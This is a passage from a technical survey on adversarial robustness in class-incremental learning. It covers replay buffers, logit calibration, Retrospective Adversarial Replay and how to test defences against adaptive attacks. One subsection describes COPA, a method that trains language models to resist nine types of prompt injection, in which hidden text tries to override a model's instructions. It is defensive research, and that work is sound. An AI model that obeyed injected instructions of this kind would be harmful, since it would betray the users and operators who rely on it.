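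The comparison with HNET is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a margin loss under attack while new classes arrive, but it can't isolate the effect of the margin because SHIELD also adds interval training and Interval MixUp. There is therefore very little direct evidence for margin losses in robust class-incremental learning. A more informative experiment would add only a hinge loss on attacked images to FLAIR or to adversarially trained iCaRL, and measure each old class's margin and sensitivity after every stage.

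## Choosing and attacking replayed examples

The defences so far mostly change the loss and take the replay buffer as given. A defender with a buffer also has to decide which images to store, how to alter them before replay, and how much weight to give them relative to new images. These decisions interact, because attacking a stored image changes what the network learns from it. Mi and colleagues designed their ICCV 2025 method around this interaction.

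### One objective for new and stored images

Their starting point is adversarial training on the new data $\mathcal{D}_t$ and the buffer $\mathcal{M}$ together:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_t\cup\mathcal{M}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Taken literally, this gives every image the same weight. In the last stage of Split CIFAR-10, 200 stored images would make up 2% of the training data. But at every step, the training algorithm draws one batch from the new data and another from the buffer. If the batches are equally large, half of the training images come from the buffer. Over 50 passes through 10,000 new images, the network then sees each stored image about 2,500 times, so it trains heavily on the old classes but with very few different examples of them.

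These are the class-incremental results on Split CIFAR-10, all with adversarial training. Robust accuracy is under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Robust | Clean forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes at once | 79.33 | 50.93 | – |
| In stages, no remedy | 19.34 | 15.65 | 91.93 |
| Experience replay, 200 images | 28.18 | 17.86 | 80.58 |
| Experience replay, 5,120 images | 61.88 | 27.28 | 37.72 |
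| DER++, 5,120 images | 68.67 | 26.95 | 23.68 |

With a buffer of 5,120 images, a tenth of the training set, robust accuracy gets only about halfway to that of joint training. With 200 images, replay adds just 2.2 points over a network with no remedy. Mi and colleagues give two reasons: adversarial training makes the network forget faster, and a small buffer makes adversarial training less effective.

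### Why attacked new images push old classes down harder

The first problem follows from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. If $p_i$ is the probability the network gives class $i$, and $y$ is the correct class, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit $z_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=p_i-\mathbb{1}[i=y].$$

For a wrong class this is simply $p_i$, so a training step pushes each wrong logit down in proportion to the probability the network currently gives it. An attack raises the loss by lowering $p_y$, which means the wrong classes must gain probability. Suppose trucks and ships are new and automobiles are old:

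| Image of a truck | Truck | Automobile (old) | Ship (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Attacked | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The attacked truck pushes the "automobile" logit down four times as hard as the clean one does. Because the classes share most of the network's weights, this can also lower that logit on images of real automobiles.

Mi and colleagues state the inequality for every old class, but the attack only guarantees that the total probability of the wrong classes rises. If the attack had made the network classify the truck as a ship, the inequality might not have held for the automobile logit. The assumption is most plausible early in a stage, when the network has learned the old classes well and the new ones hardly at all.

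The effect is reversed for stored images. Training on an attacked automobile image lowers the "truck" logit more than training on a clean one, which protects the old class. This explains why adversarial training on the stored images alone reduces forgetting, while adversarial training on all images increases it.

If the damage comes from new classes pushing down the scores of old ones, it should be much smaller when the tester reveals the task, because the new classes can then no longer be predicted. The measurements are consistent with this. With 200 stored images, adversarial training raised clean forgetting from 60.00 to 80.58 points in the class-incremental setting, but only from 5.00 to 10.23 in the task-incremental setting, where the task is revealed. Mi and colleagues also found larger gradients at the output layer for attacked images than for clean ones. This is weaker evidence, since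 the size of the whole gradient doesn't show how much of it falls on old classes.

### Why a small buffer weakens adversarial training

By the last stage, a buffer of 200 images can hold 25 automobile images. A network that trains on the same 25 images thousands of times can learn to resist attacks on them without becoming robust on other automobiles. PGD then finds few useful changes to them during training, and its search directions reflect the stored images more than the class as a whole.

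Mi and colleagues call this gradient obfuscation. To measure it, they compared the gradient directions of incrementally and jointly trained robust networks. The directions differed considerably, though less with 5,120 stored images than with 200. The term usually means that gradients mislead an attacker, but this comparison can't show that, because two networks' gradients can differ and still be effective for attacking each network. Overfitting to the buffer would explain the results equally well.

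Better evidence comes from RayS, an attack that uses only the network's predicted labels. For replay with TRADES and 200 stored images, Mi and colleagues report in their supplement a "defense success rate" of 7.55% under RayS, compared with a robust accuracy of 15.53% under AutoAttack. If the two figures measure the same thing, the attack with less information lowered accuracy much further, which is a typical sign of misleading gradients. With 5,120 stored images, the figures are 17.90% under RayS and 16.18% under AutoAttack, so the sign disappears, as expected if the small buffer caused the problem.

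### Calibrating past, current and future classes

The remedy for faster forgetting changes the logits during training. It subtracts a value $v_i$ from each logit before computing the loss:

$$z_i^{\text{cal}}=z_i-v_i,\qquad v_i=-\log\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}-\alpha_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of images of class $i$ in the buffer and the new data, and $\alpha_i$ is a setting. Rare classes get a larger $v_i$. If we ignore $\alpha_i$, having 25 stored automobiles and 5,000 new trucks lowers the "automobile" logit by $\log 200\approx5.3$ more than the "truck" logit.

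Lowering the logits of old classes during calibration protects those classes, because the gradient on a wrong class's logit equals that class's probability, and the calibration shrinks that probability. For the attacked truck above, the calibrated probability of "automobile" falls from 0.60 to less than 0.01, so the training step barely lowers the "automobile" logit. The calibration has the opposite effect for a stored automobile that an attack makes the network classify as a truck. If the network gives "truck" 0.60, "automobile" 0.30 and "ship" 0.10, the calibrated probability of "truck" is 0.86, and the training step lowers the "truck" logit more than it would without calibration.

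Mi and colleagues explain in the preprint that the network uses the original logits at test time. During training, an automobile image therefore counts as correct only if its original "automobile" logit exceeds its "truck" logit by more than 5.3, while a truck image can count as correct even if its "truck" logit is almost 5.3 below its "automobile" logit. The calibration requires a wide margin for old classes and allows a negative margin for new ones.

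This correction may be larger than the class imbalance requires. If each step draws 32 new and 32 stored images, the network sees about 16 images of each new class and four of each old class. An offset of $\log 4\approx1.4$ would compensate for this ratio. The larger offset protects old classes further but makes new ones harder to learn.

Future classes get the average $v_i$ of all classes seen so far. They need a value because the network has outputs for all ten classes from the beginning. If the calibration lowered only the past and current logits, the future logits would be relatively high, and training would push them down harder before the network had seen any images of those classes. In the third stage, with 50 images stored for each of four old classes, $v_i$ is about 5.3 for past classes, 0.7 for current classes and 3.8 for future classes, again without $\alpha_i$.

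X-DER uses a more extreme version, masking old classes completely when training on new images, which corresponds to an infinite $v_i$. According to Mi and colleagues, this holds back the learning of new classes.

Mi and colleagues set the calibration's $\alpha_i$ to 3.5 but don't specify for which classes, so anyone who reimplements the calibration should check how it uses $\alpha_i$. If all past and current classes had the same value, future classes, which receive the average, would have it too, and it would cancel out of the probabilities. They write that a larger value protects old classes more, which would be true if the value applied only to current classes.

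### Storing images that withstand the attack

The remedy for the second problem is to choose stored images by how well they resist PGD. Training already runs ten PGD steps on each new image, and the algorithm counts the number of steps, $k$, after which the network misclassifies the image. This count ranges from 0, for an image that withstands the whole attack, to 10, for one that is misclassified after every step. The algorithm stores a random sample of the images with $k<5$ in the buffer.

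Suppose the network first mistakes a truck for an automobile after the seventh step and gets it wrong from then on. The network is wrong after four of the steps, so $k=4$ and the truck qualifies. If it had been wrong from the third step on, $k$ would be 8 and the truck would not qualify. Counting these failures adds almost no training time because training runs the attack anyway. Mi and colleagues measured 358 seconds per pass over the data with their additions and 356 without.

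A high $k$ suggests that an image lies near a decision boundary or even on the wrong side of it. Mi and colleagues regard such images as outliers that fit the current boundary too closely. They argue that the remaining images represent the class better and are easier to remember, and they choose among them at random to keep the buffer varied.

### How much robustness the method adds

The table below shows class-incremental results for adding both remedies to replay with ordinary adversarial training and to replay with TRADES, which trains on clean images and penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under 20-step PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack.

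| Dataset and buffer | Adversarial training | With both remedies | TRADES | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 | 28.18 / 17.86 / 16.94 | 35.68 / 18.40 / 18.16 | 22.42 / 15.72 / 15.53 | 43.34 / 19.85 / 18.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,120 | 61.88 / 27.28 / 26.69 | 64.34 / 31.31 / 30.49 | 20.36 / 16.30 / 16.18 | 39.80 / 23.07 / 21.98 |
| CIFAR-100, 500 | 11.94 / 5.66 / 5.54 | 24.14 / 7.13 / 6.68 | 7.59 / 5.43 / 5.11 | 23.24 / 9.93 / 7.50 |
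| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 18.77 / 7.20 / 7.01 | 31.93 / 9.61 / 9.16 | 9.50 / 5.35 / 5.01 | 28.73 / 12.75 / 11.02 |

The method improves all of these figures, but the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still almost 20 points below the 50.93% of joint adversarial training. With ordinary adversarial training, the two remedies add 0.5 points under PGD with the small buffer and 4.0 with the large one. Enlarging the buffer from 200 to 5,120 images without either remedy adds 9.4 points, so this is the better first step for a defender who can store more images.

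The largest improvements, including the headline 34.17-point reduction in robust forgetting, are over TRADES, which is a weak baseline here. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about what a network would get by recognising only the last two classes, and is slightly lower with 5,120 stored images than with 200. Mi and colleagues note that they could not tune each baseline.

The comparison with FLAIR+ is only rough because its training details differ. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the method of Mi and colleagues needed 5,120 stored images to match FLAIR+ with 2,000. On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 images, their method's best result was 11.02%, compared with 14.43% for FLAIR+.

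On Split Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes in ten stages, Mi and colleagues tested only TRADES, with two random seeds. Accuracy under AutoAttack stayed below 3%, leaving little robustness to compare. With 200 stored images, their additions raised it from 1.92% to 2.05%, well within the spread between runs. With 5,120, they raised it from 2.21% to 2.79%, and clean accuracy rose from 7.24% to 10.95%.

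The same remedies helped a vision transformer far more than the ResNet-18 in the table. With 200 stored CIFAR-10 images and ordinary adversarial training, they raised the transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack from 17.71% to 30.24%, compared with a gain of about one point for the ResNet-18. The supplement doesn't explain the difference, so this result needs replication.

For the ResNet with 200 stored images, ordinary adversarial training and both remedies, the reported clean accuracy is inconsistent. It is 47.70% in one table in the supplement but 35.68% elsewhere. The two reported robust accuracies, 18.20% and 18.40%, nearly agree.

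Mi and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it, using versions of PGD and AutoAttack that include the calibration. These attacks were weaker overall. With TRADES and 200 stored CIFAR-10 images, AutoAttack left an accuracy of 41.76% when it included the calibration and 18.35% when it didn't. The deployed network doesn't use the calibration, so an attack that includes it targets the wrong function, and the lower figure is the relevant measure of robustness.

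### Which remedy does the work

The ablation uses TRADES on CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images. Robust accuracy and forgetting are under PGD.

| Components | Class-incremental, clean | Class-incremental, robust | Class-incremental, robust forgetting | Task-incremental, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.42 | 15.72 | 64.95 | 51.33 |
| Selection only | 18.21 | 15.50 | – | 59.50 |
| Calibration of past and current classes | 37.88 | 18.58 | 21.77 | 53.64 |
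| The same, with selection | 37.45 | 19.81 | 9.61 | 55.71 |
| The same, with future classes | 43.34 | 19.85 | 30.78 | 59.41 |

In the class-incremental setting, most of the improvement comes from the calibration, and selection alone gives none. Adding selection to the calibration raises robust accuracy by 1.23 points, but the results varied by almost two points between seeds. Mi and colleagues take this gain as proof that the selected images describe the data better, but three runs are too few to establish that.

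The reverse is true in the task-incremental setting, where selection alone does as well as the full method and beats random storage by about eight points. It makes sense that calibration matters less here, since it is meant to settle the competition between old and new classes.

The very low robust forgetting in the fourth row is partly due to how little the network had learned. Its final average is 19.81% over five tasks, so robust accuracy on the first four can average at most 24.8% at the end. Adding back the 9.61 points of forgetting gives an average of at most 34.4% when each task was at its best, compared with at least 65% without the remedies. Calibrating future classes restored some of the network's ability to learn.

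The threshold for $k$ matters less than one would expect from the argument for it. In the task-incremental setting without calibration, robust accuracy was 59.50% when the buffer accepted images with $k<5$ and 59.88% when it excluded only those with $k=10$, which the network misclassifies after every attack step. Some of these are misclassified even before the attack. Accepting only images that withstood all ten steps gave a slightly lower robust accuracy of 56.92%. These results support excluding images that fail after every step, but not restricting the buffer to the most robust images.

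### Moving stored images towards the new classes

Kumari, Wang and colleagues take the opposite approach in *Retrospective Adversarial Replay for Continual Learning* (2022), deliberately creating images near the boundary to reduce ordinary forgetting. They argue that the images most at risk resemble the new classes, and that a small random buffer contains too few of them.

Their method, RAR, works as follows for each batch of new images:

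1. Update a copy of the network on the new images alone. This copy shows what the network would forget if it took the step without replay.
2. Choose some stored images with any existing selection method.
3. Pair each stored image with the new image that lies closest to it in a hidden layer of the copy and has a different label.
4. Alter the stored image within a small budget so that its hidden representation moves towards that of its partner.
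5. Train the real network on the new images, the stored images and the altered images, which keep their old labels.

For a stored image $x_o$ with a new partner $x_n$, and with $\phi'$ the hidden layer of the copy, step 4 looks for

$$\tilde x_o=\arg\min_{z}\|\phi'(z)-\phi'(x_n)\|_2\quad\text{with } z \text{ within the budget around } x_o.$$

The total loss is

$$L(x_n)+\lambda\,L(\tilde x_o)+(1-\lambda)\,L(x_o),$$

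so $\lambda$ moves weight from the unaltered to the altered stored images without giving replay more weight overall.

RAR attacks only the stored images. By the earlier gradient argument, this is the harmless half of adversarial training: an altered automobile pushes "truck" down, while no altered trucks push "automobile" down. The results agree with that. On Split CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, where the network saw each batch of new images only once, Kumari and colleagues measured these clean results:

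| Method | Clean accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 25.7 | 51.3 |
| With random changes of the same size | 28.5 | 41.9 |
| With GMED | 30.4 | 39.0 |
| With RAR | 33.2 | 37.6 |
| With RAR and Mixup | 37.2 | 27.4 |

GMED, an earlier method, edits each stored image independently, based on how much its loss would rise after an update on the new data. RAR's lead over GMED suggests that aiming the edits at a particular new image helps. But random changes provide more than a third of RAR's gain in accuracy, so part of the benefit comes simply from more variety. With 1,000 stored images, RAR's lead over plain replay shrinks from 7.5 to 4.5 points. At that buffer size, adding RAR to MIR, a method that replays the images whose loss would rise most, didn't improve accuracy.

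The Mixup version blends two stored images and then attacks the blend. If the images come from different old classes, such as birds and automobiles, and the attack moves the blend towards the truck class, training covers the boundaries between all three classes. TABA also uses boundary samples but never mixes two old classes.

Kumari and colleagues report only clean accuracy and forgetting, so these results don't show whether RAR makes a classifier harder to fool. Their attack also takes only two steps and doesn't change new images, so the network isn't trained to resist changes to a new image, such as one of a truck.

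### Replaying what the model handles worst

Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, also favour difficult examples, but for language models. They defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to override a model's intended instructions by hiding others in the text it processes. The model learns to resist nine types of injection, one after another.

Each stored example consists of an attack prompt $x$, a safe response $y_s$ and an unsafe response $y_u$. Its margin measures how strongly the model $\pi_\theta$ prefers the safe response:

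$$m=\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x)$$

The probability of replaying an example is proportional to $e^{-m/\eta}$, where $m$ is its margin and $\eta$ controls how strongly replay favours low margins. With $\eta=1$ and three examples with margins of −1, 1 and 3, the first is replayed 87% of the time, the second 12% and the third 2%. COPA recomputes all margins at the start of each stage because later training may have weakened an earlier defence. It also balances replay across attack types.

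With a buffer of only 60 examples, this rule reduced the attack success rate from 0.163 under uniform replay to 0.035. The share of attacks that failed, averaged over all stages, rose from 0.600 to 0.850. Sood and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, so it is hard to judge how stable these differences are. The training algorithm mattered at least as much as the replay rule. GRPO, which samples new responses from the current model and rewards the safe ones, gave the attack success rate of 0.035, while DPO, which learns directly from the stored pairs of responses, gave 0.335.

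COPA's margin compares two fixed responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. Unlike the distance from an input to a decision boundary, it doesn't measure how much an attacker would have to change the prompt to get the unsafe response. It also depends on the lengths of the responses. A long safe response usually has a lower total probability than a short unsafe one, so an example can have a low margin even if the model would refuse the attack.

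### Do these methods disagree about boundary samples?

One group of researchers avoids storing boundary samples, another generates them, and a third replays the most difficult examples most often. They disagree partly because their aims differ and partly because they make different decisions at different times.

| Method | What it decides | When it measures difficulty | What its authors measured |
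|---|---|---|---|
| Mi and colleagues | Which new images to store | While the network learns their class | Clean and robust accuracy |
| RAR | How to alter stored images | At each later training step | Clean accuracy and forgetting |
| COPA | How often to replay stored examples | At the start of each later stage | Attack success rate |

When a network learns automobiles in the first stage, its only boundary might be between automobiles and airplanes, so the automobiles near it are those that look like airplanes. Four stages later the network learns trucks, and the automobiles most at risk are those that look like trucks. These may have been far from every boundary when the algorithm chose which examples to store. A storage rule can't use a boundary that doesn't exist yet, whereas RAR searches for the new boundary during replay.

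A bad choice of which example to store can also last longer than a bad choice of which to replay. If the buffer holds 25 examples of automobiles, an unusual one takes up 4% of that space until the algorithm replaces it, and the network may train on it thousands of times. A replay rule that selects the wrong example can select a better one once the margins change.

How close replayed examples should be to the boundary depends on the aim. To reduce forgetting, it can be enough for an image to lie close to the boundary and keep its label. Adversarial training also has to protect a whole box around the image, and if that box reaches into another class, the network has to misclassify part of one or the other. Robust training therefore has a reason, which ordinary replay lacks, to avoid the most extreme boundary samples. This fits Bai and colleagues' results, in which storing boundary samples helped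 slightly under PGD but hurt under AutoAttack.

COPA's tasks avoid much of this conflict. A new type of injection doesn't change which response is safe, so training on a difficult old example rarely interferes with the new task. In an incremental classifier, however, every new class takes over part of the input space previously assigned to old classes.

There is little direct evidence against boundary samples in robust replay. Mi and colleagues never filled a buffer with only high-$k$ images. They tested ASER, which favours representative images close to the new classes. With adversarial training and a buffer of 200 images, ASER reached a robust accuracy of 14.06%, compared with 17.86% for random storage. But ASER trained for 20 passes per task instead of 50, which could explain the difference.

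A defender could also combine storage and replay rules by leaving out images with $k=10$ when filling the buffer, then replaying the stored images with the smallest current margins more often or moving them towards the new classes as RAR does. Testing every combination of several storage and replay rules under the same adversarial training would show whether boundary samples themselves hurt robustness or whether the effect depends only on when the algorithm selects them.

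### Replay without stored examples

A defender who faces a sequence of attacks may not need a buffer of stored examples. Dai and colleagues note that simply fine-tuning a network on a new attack weakens its defence against earlier ones, so some form of replay is still useful. AIR, the method in *Defense without Forgetting*, replaces stored examples with the old network's responses to altered versions of the current images. It adds random variations to these images and mixes them with each other, then trains the new network to agree with the old one on the results.

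This works because the current data still contain every class, so the old network's response to an altered automobile can be measured. In the class-incremental setting, the new network can't learn where automobiles lie from varied and mixed images of new trucks and ships.

According to the Paper Notes summary, the prototype replay described in the previous section uses artificial features instead of stored images. These features could in principle represent classes that are no longer in the training data, but PGD can't attack them in the usual way because they have no pixels to change. In robust class-incremental learning, even a few real images of each old class therefore provide a starting point for attacks on the whole network, which artificial features can't.

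## Checking whether a defence holds

The robust accuracy reported for each defence so far is only an upper bound, because an attack that was not tried could lower it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

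An incremental classifier needs the same checks as any other, but the result can also depend on the order in which it learns the classes and the size of the replay buffer.

### Fix the attacker before the test

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask defenders to start with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. Without one, nobody can refute the claim that a defence works. The threat model should include the perturbation budget, and the defender should choose it before seeing any results, because almost every defence looks good at some small enough budget. DGP, for example, looks much better at 2/255 than at larger budgets.

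Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the whole defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet both conditions, but a network's weights don't, since replacing them means retraining.

The attacker may also have a model from an earlier stage, as in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, so the defence also needs a transfer test between stages. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) warns that AutoAttack's software may return the original image by default when an attack fails. A tester who runs a later model on the saved output would then be testing partly on clean images.

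### When PGD and AutoAttack disagree

Bai and colleagues tested a baseline called Boundary Exemplar, which is adversarially trained iCaRL with some boundary samples in its buffer. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD was 36.91%, compared with 36.83% without boundary samples, a difference of eight images if the test covered all 10,000 test images. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 66.52% against 60.36%. A researcher who used only PGD would have ranked Boundary Exemplar above the version without boundary samples and probably concluded that boundary samples add six points of clean accuracy without reducing robustness.

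Under AutoAttack, Boundary Exemplar scored 10.88% and plain adversarial training 16.71%, so storing boundary samples reduced robust accuracy by about a third. Mixup, by contrast, rose from last of the four adversarially trained methods under PGD to first under AutoAttack.

One likely reason is that the PGD test used the same seven steps of 2/255 as the training, so it measured resistance to the attack the networks had trained on. AutoAttack uses other losses and automatically checks whether its search has converged. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are also targeted, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*.

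A gap of 20 points or more between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack is a warning sign. When Mi and colleagues tested adversarially trained experience replay with 20-step PGD, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by less than one further point at either buffer size. Too few PGD steps could explain part of the gap in Bai and colleagues' results. iCaRL classifies by the nearest class average, so the gap could also arise if one of the attacks targeted the logits instead. Repeating the PGD test with 20 and then 100 steps would show how much the number of steps matters.

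AutoAttack can fail too. It includes improved versions of PGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should be no higher than under PGD, but in Mi and colleagues' task-incremental results it often is. With 2,000 stored CIFAR-100 images, adversarially trained replay scores 21.16% under PGD and 24.04% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack probably counted all 100 classes as possible answers. It would then stop as soon as the network classified a truck as a tulip, even if tulips belonged to another task. That isn't an error in task-incremental testing, where the network is given the task and chooses only among its classes.

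The remedy is to remove the other tasks' logits before the attack. On Split CIFAR-10, this leaves only two logits per task, but AutoAttack's targeted logit-ratio loss needs the third- and fourth-highest logits, so the tester has to substitute another loss. An image should count as robust only if it survives both PGD and AutoAttack.

### An attack written for the defence

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every defence, so it can't exploit the particular weakness of a new one. Carlini and colleagues think testing with unadapted attacks is of very limited use, and they ask defenders to work out why an existing attack might fail and then change it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports successful attacks on thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, so even a defender's own adaptive attacks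 may not be enough.

An adaptive attack should at least be stronger than the standard version, as *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* recommends. Mi and colleagues' adaptive AutoAttack, which includes their logit calibration, was weaker in all four class-incremental tests. These are the accuracies it left for replay with TRADES and both remedies:

| Dataset and buffer | Standard AutoAttack | AutoAttack with calibration |
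|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 | 18.35 | 41.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,120 | 21.98 | 35.29 |
| CIFAR-100, 500 | 7.50 | 20.61 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 11.02 | 25.85 |

The defence from Mi and colleagues still lacks a serious adaptive test. They take the right-hand column as a sign that it is robust, but the attack used there is weaker than the standard one and can't show that.

A better attack would exploit the negative margin that the calibration tolerates for new classes. Images from these classes may be the easiest to push towards old classes, so the tester could run a targeted attack on each image towards every old class in turn.

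Other defences need different attacks. When SHIELD has no task label, it uses the most confident classifier's prediction, so the attacker should try to make the wrong task's classifier more confident. FLAIR matches the old network's response in only one attack direction at each training step, so many random restarts might find unprotected directions.

### Signs that gradients mislead the attack

Gradients can become useless to an attacker when the defence contains an operation without a proper derivative, when it behaves randomly at test time, or when a very long computation makes them vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of this. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) checks a defence for ordinary classifiers against all of them:

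| Sign of obfuscation | Why it is suspicious | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat many-step attacks | The longer search is probably stuck | Accuracy of 76.31% after one PGD step, 43.65% after 20 |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker has more information | 59.17% with images made on another network, 43.65% white-box |
| An unlimited budget doesn't reduce accuracy to zero | The attacker could replace the whole image | 0% at 255/255 |
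| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD missed | Following the gradient should work better than guessing | None found in 100 samples per image |
| A larger budget does no more damage | The larger region contains the smaller one | 43.65%, 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |

The defence shows none of the signs, though two of the checks are weak. One used 100 random samples, while Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more. The other used a single PGD step, which may use only part of the perturbation budget, so FGSM with the full budget would be a stricter comparison.

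Several results from earlier sections show such signs. All the domain-incremental networks that Khan and colleagues tested appear to be more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, and the accuracy Wang and colleagues report under PGD rises when the budget doubles. Weak attack settings or mislabelled tables could explain these results, but even then the figures aren't evidence of robustness.

The black-box check gives Mi and colleagues some support. Plain replay with TRADES kept less accuracy under RayS, which sees only predicted labels, than under AutoAttack in three of four class-incremental tests. With both remedies, accuracy was lower under RayS in only one test, and by less than a point (17.49% against 18.35%). If the two figures measure the same thing, the remedies reduced gradient obfuscation.

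The tester should run these checks separately for each task. Suppose that a white-box attack leaves 20% accuracy on the oldest of five tasks and 50% on each of the others, while a black-box attack leaves 10% and 55%. The white-box attack is stronger on average, leaving 44% accuracy against 46%, but the black-box attack is stronger on the oldest task, which suggests that the gradients there are misleading. This could easily happen if the network has overfitted to a few stored images of its old classes.

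Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a defence is sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examines Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network. The defence passed all five, yet most of its apparent robustness disappeared when the attack averaged gradients over the noise.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes another problem that the five signs miss. An attack is often designed to raise one logit and lower another. If one logit has a much larger gradient, the attack mostly follows that gradient and moves the input in a poor direction. This made four defences look more robust than they were. The problem could be common in incremental classifiers, because the logits of old and new classes may well differ greatly in sensitivity. Comparing the sizes of the two gradients for each pair of classes would test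 this guess.

### Low forgetting can mean low robustness

A method can score well on robustness forgetting because it never became robust. Mi and colleagues' task-incremental results on CIFAR-10, with 5,120 stored images and 20-step PGD, include a clear case. SCORE is another variant of adversarial training.

| Added to experience replay | Robust accuracy | Robustness forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 56.59 | 19.34 |
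| TRADES | 64.36 | 12.47 |
| TRADES with both remedies | 69.25 | 5.33 |
| SCORE | 14.66 | 2.53 |

SCORE has the lowest forgetting and by far the lowest robust accuracy. (Mi and colleagues suspect that its settings didn't suit continual learning, so this isn't a verdict on SCORE itself.)

A reader can often detect this from two published averages. With $K$ tasks, the final robust accuracies add up to $KR_K$, and the newest task contributes between 0 and 100 of that. The average peak $\bar P$ of the earlier tasks, in per cent, therefore satisfies

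$$F_K^{\text{rob}}+\max\Big(0,\frac{KR_K-100}{K-1}\Big)\;\le\;\bar P\;\le\;F_K^{\text{rob}}+\frac{KR_K}{K-1}.$$

For SCORE, the average peak is at most 20.9%, so the network had little robustness to forget. For TRADES with both remedies, it is at least 66.9%, so the network became robust on its early tasks and mostly stayed robust on them.

Publishing the robust accuracy on each task after every stage would make such bounds unnecessary. Bai and colleagues plot the average over all classes seen so far, which shows when robustness falls but not on which tasks.

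### Class order, buffer size and a joint control

Bai and colleagues keep the class order fixed so that all methods face the same sequence. This makes the comparison fair, but the methods' ranking may hold only for that sequence. Ten classes can be split into an ordered sequence of five pairs in 113,400 ways, too many to test. Five runs are enough to put each pair in each position once, and a few more runs with different pairs would show whether it matters which classes arrive together.

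Buffer size can change a ranking as well. Mi and colleagues adversarially trained four replay methods on CIFAR-10 and measured these class-incremental accuracies under PGD:

| Replay method | 200 stored images | 5,120 stored images |
|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 17.86 | 27.28 |
| X-DER | 16.82 | 19.24 |
| DER | 16.44 | 23.26 |
| DER++ | 14.46 | 26.95 |

DER++ ranks last with the small buffer but almost ties for first with the large one, where X-DER falls to last. A defender should therefore look for results from a buffer close to the size the application allows.

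The last comparison is with a network adversarially trained on all classes at once, which shows how much robustness the classifier lost by learning in stages. Mi and colleagues' best incremental result on CIFAR-10 under PGD is about three fifths of their joint network's. Bai and colleagues didn't train a joint network, so we can't tell from their results how much robustness was lost to incremental learning and how much to the general difficulty of robust classification.

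Training time is a poor reason to leave out the control. One pass over the data took 1,787 seconds for joint adversarial training and 356 seconds for each stage of replay. With 50 passes, the joint network and the five-stage run would each take about 25 hours on one graphics card. The same joint network serves as the control for every class order and buffer size. It should have access to any extra data the incremental network uses.

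### Which published scores are comparable

This table lists the main test conditions. The first five rows are class-incremental and the last two task-incremental.

| Defence | Dataset | Stages | Stored images | Budget | Strongest attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 100 per class, plus unlabelled images | 8/255 | 20-step PGD | None known |
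| TABA | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 5 | 2,000 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | No |
| FLAIR+ | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 2,000 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | None known |
| Mi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 200 or 5,120 | 8/255 | AutoAttack, RayS | Yes, but weaker than the standard attack |
| Mi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 10 | 500 or 2,000 | 8/255 | AutoAttack, RayS | Yes, but weaker than the standard attack |
| DGP | CIFAR-100 | 10 | None | 2/255 | AutoAttack | None known |
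| SHIELD | CIFAR-100 | 10 | None | Probably 2/255 | AutoAttack | None known |

The CIFAR-10 AutoAttack scores reported for TABA, for FLAIR+ and by Mi and colleagues are the closest to comparable, since they share the number of stages, the budget and the attack. But Bai and colleagues' and Cho and colleagues' results for the same baseline differ by nine points, so a smaller difference between two studies may not be due to the defence. The scores therefore can't rank FLAIR+, at 30.06%, against Mi and colleagues' best result, 30.49% with a larger buffer. Cho and colleagues ran both FLAIR+ and TABA, and their comparison is better evidence that FLAIR+ beats TABA than scores from separate studies.

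On CIFAR-100, Mi and colleagues' method and TABA both reach about 11% with 2,000 stored images. But TABA learned the classes in five stages and the other method in ten, so the scores don't show that the methods are equally good.

Chen and colleagues tested only with PGD, so their 40.15% on CIFAR-10 isn't comparable with AutoAttack scores. DGP and SHIELD can reasonably be compared with each other, but not with the class-incremental methods.

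The table leaves out EAT and training on robust features because their tests were too weak, and neither can be ranked until it is tested again. Kwon and Kim tested EAT with only four steps of PGD, and the evidence for training on robust features comes from transferred attacks.

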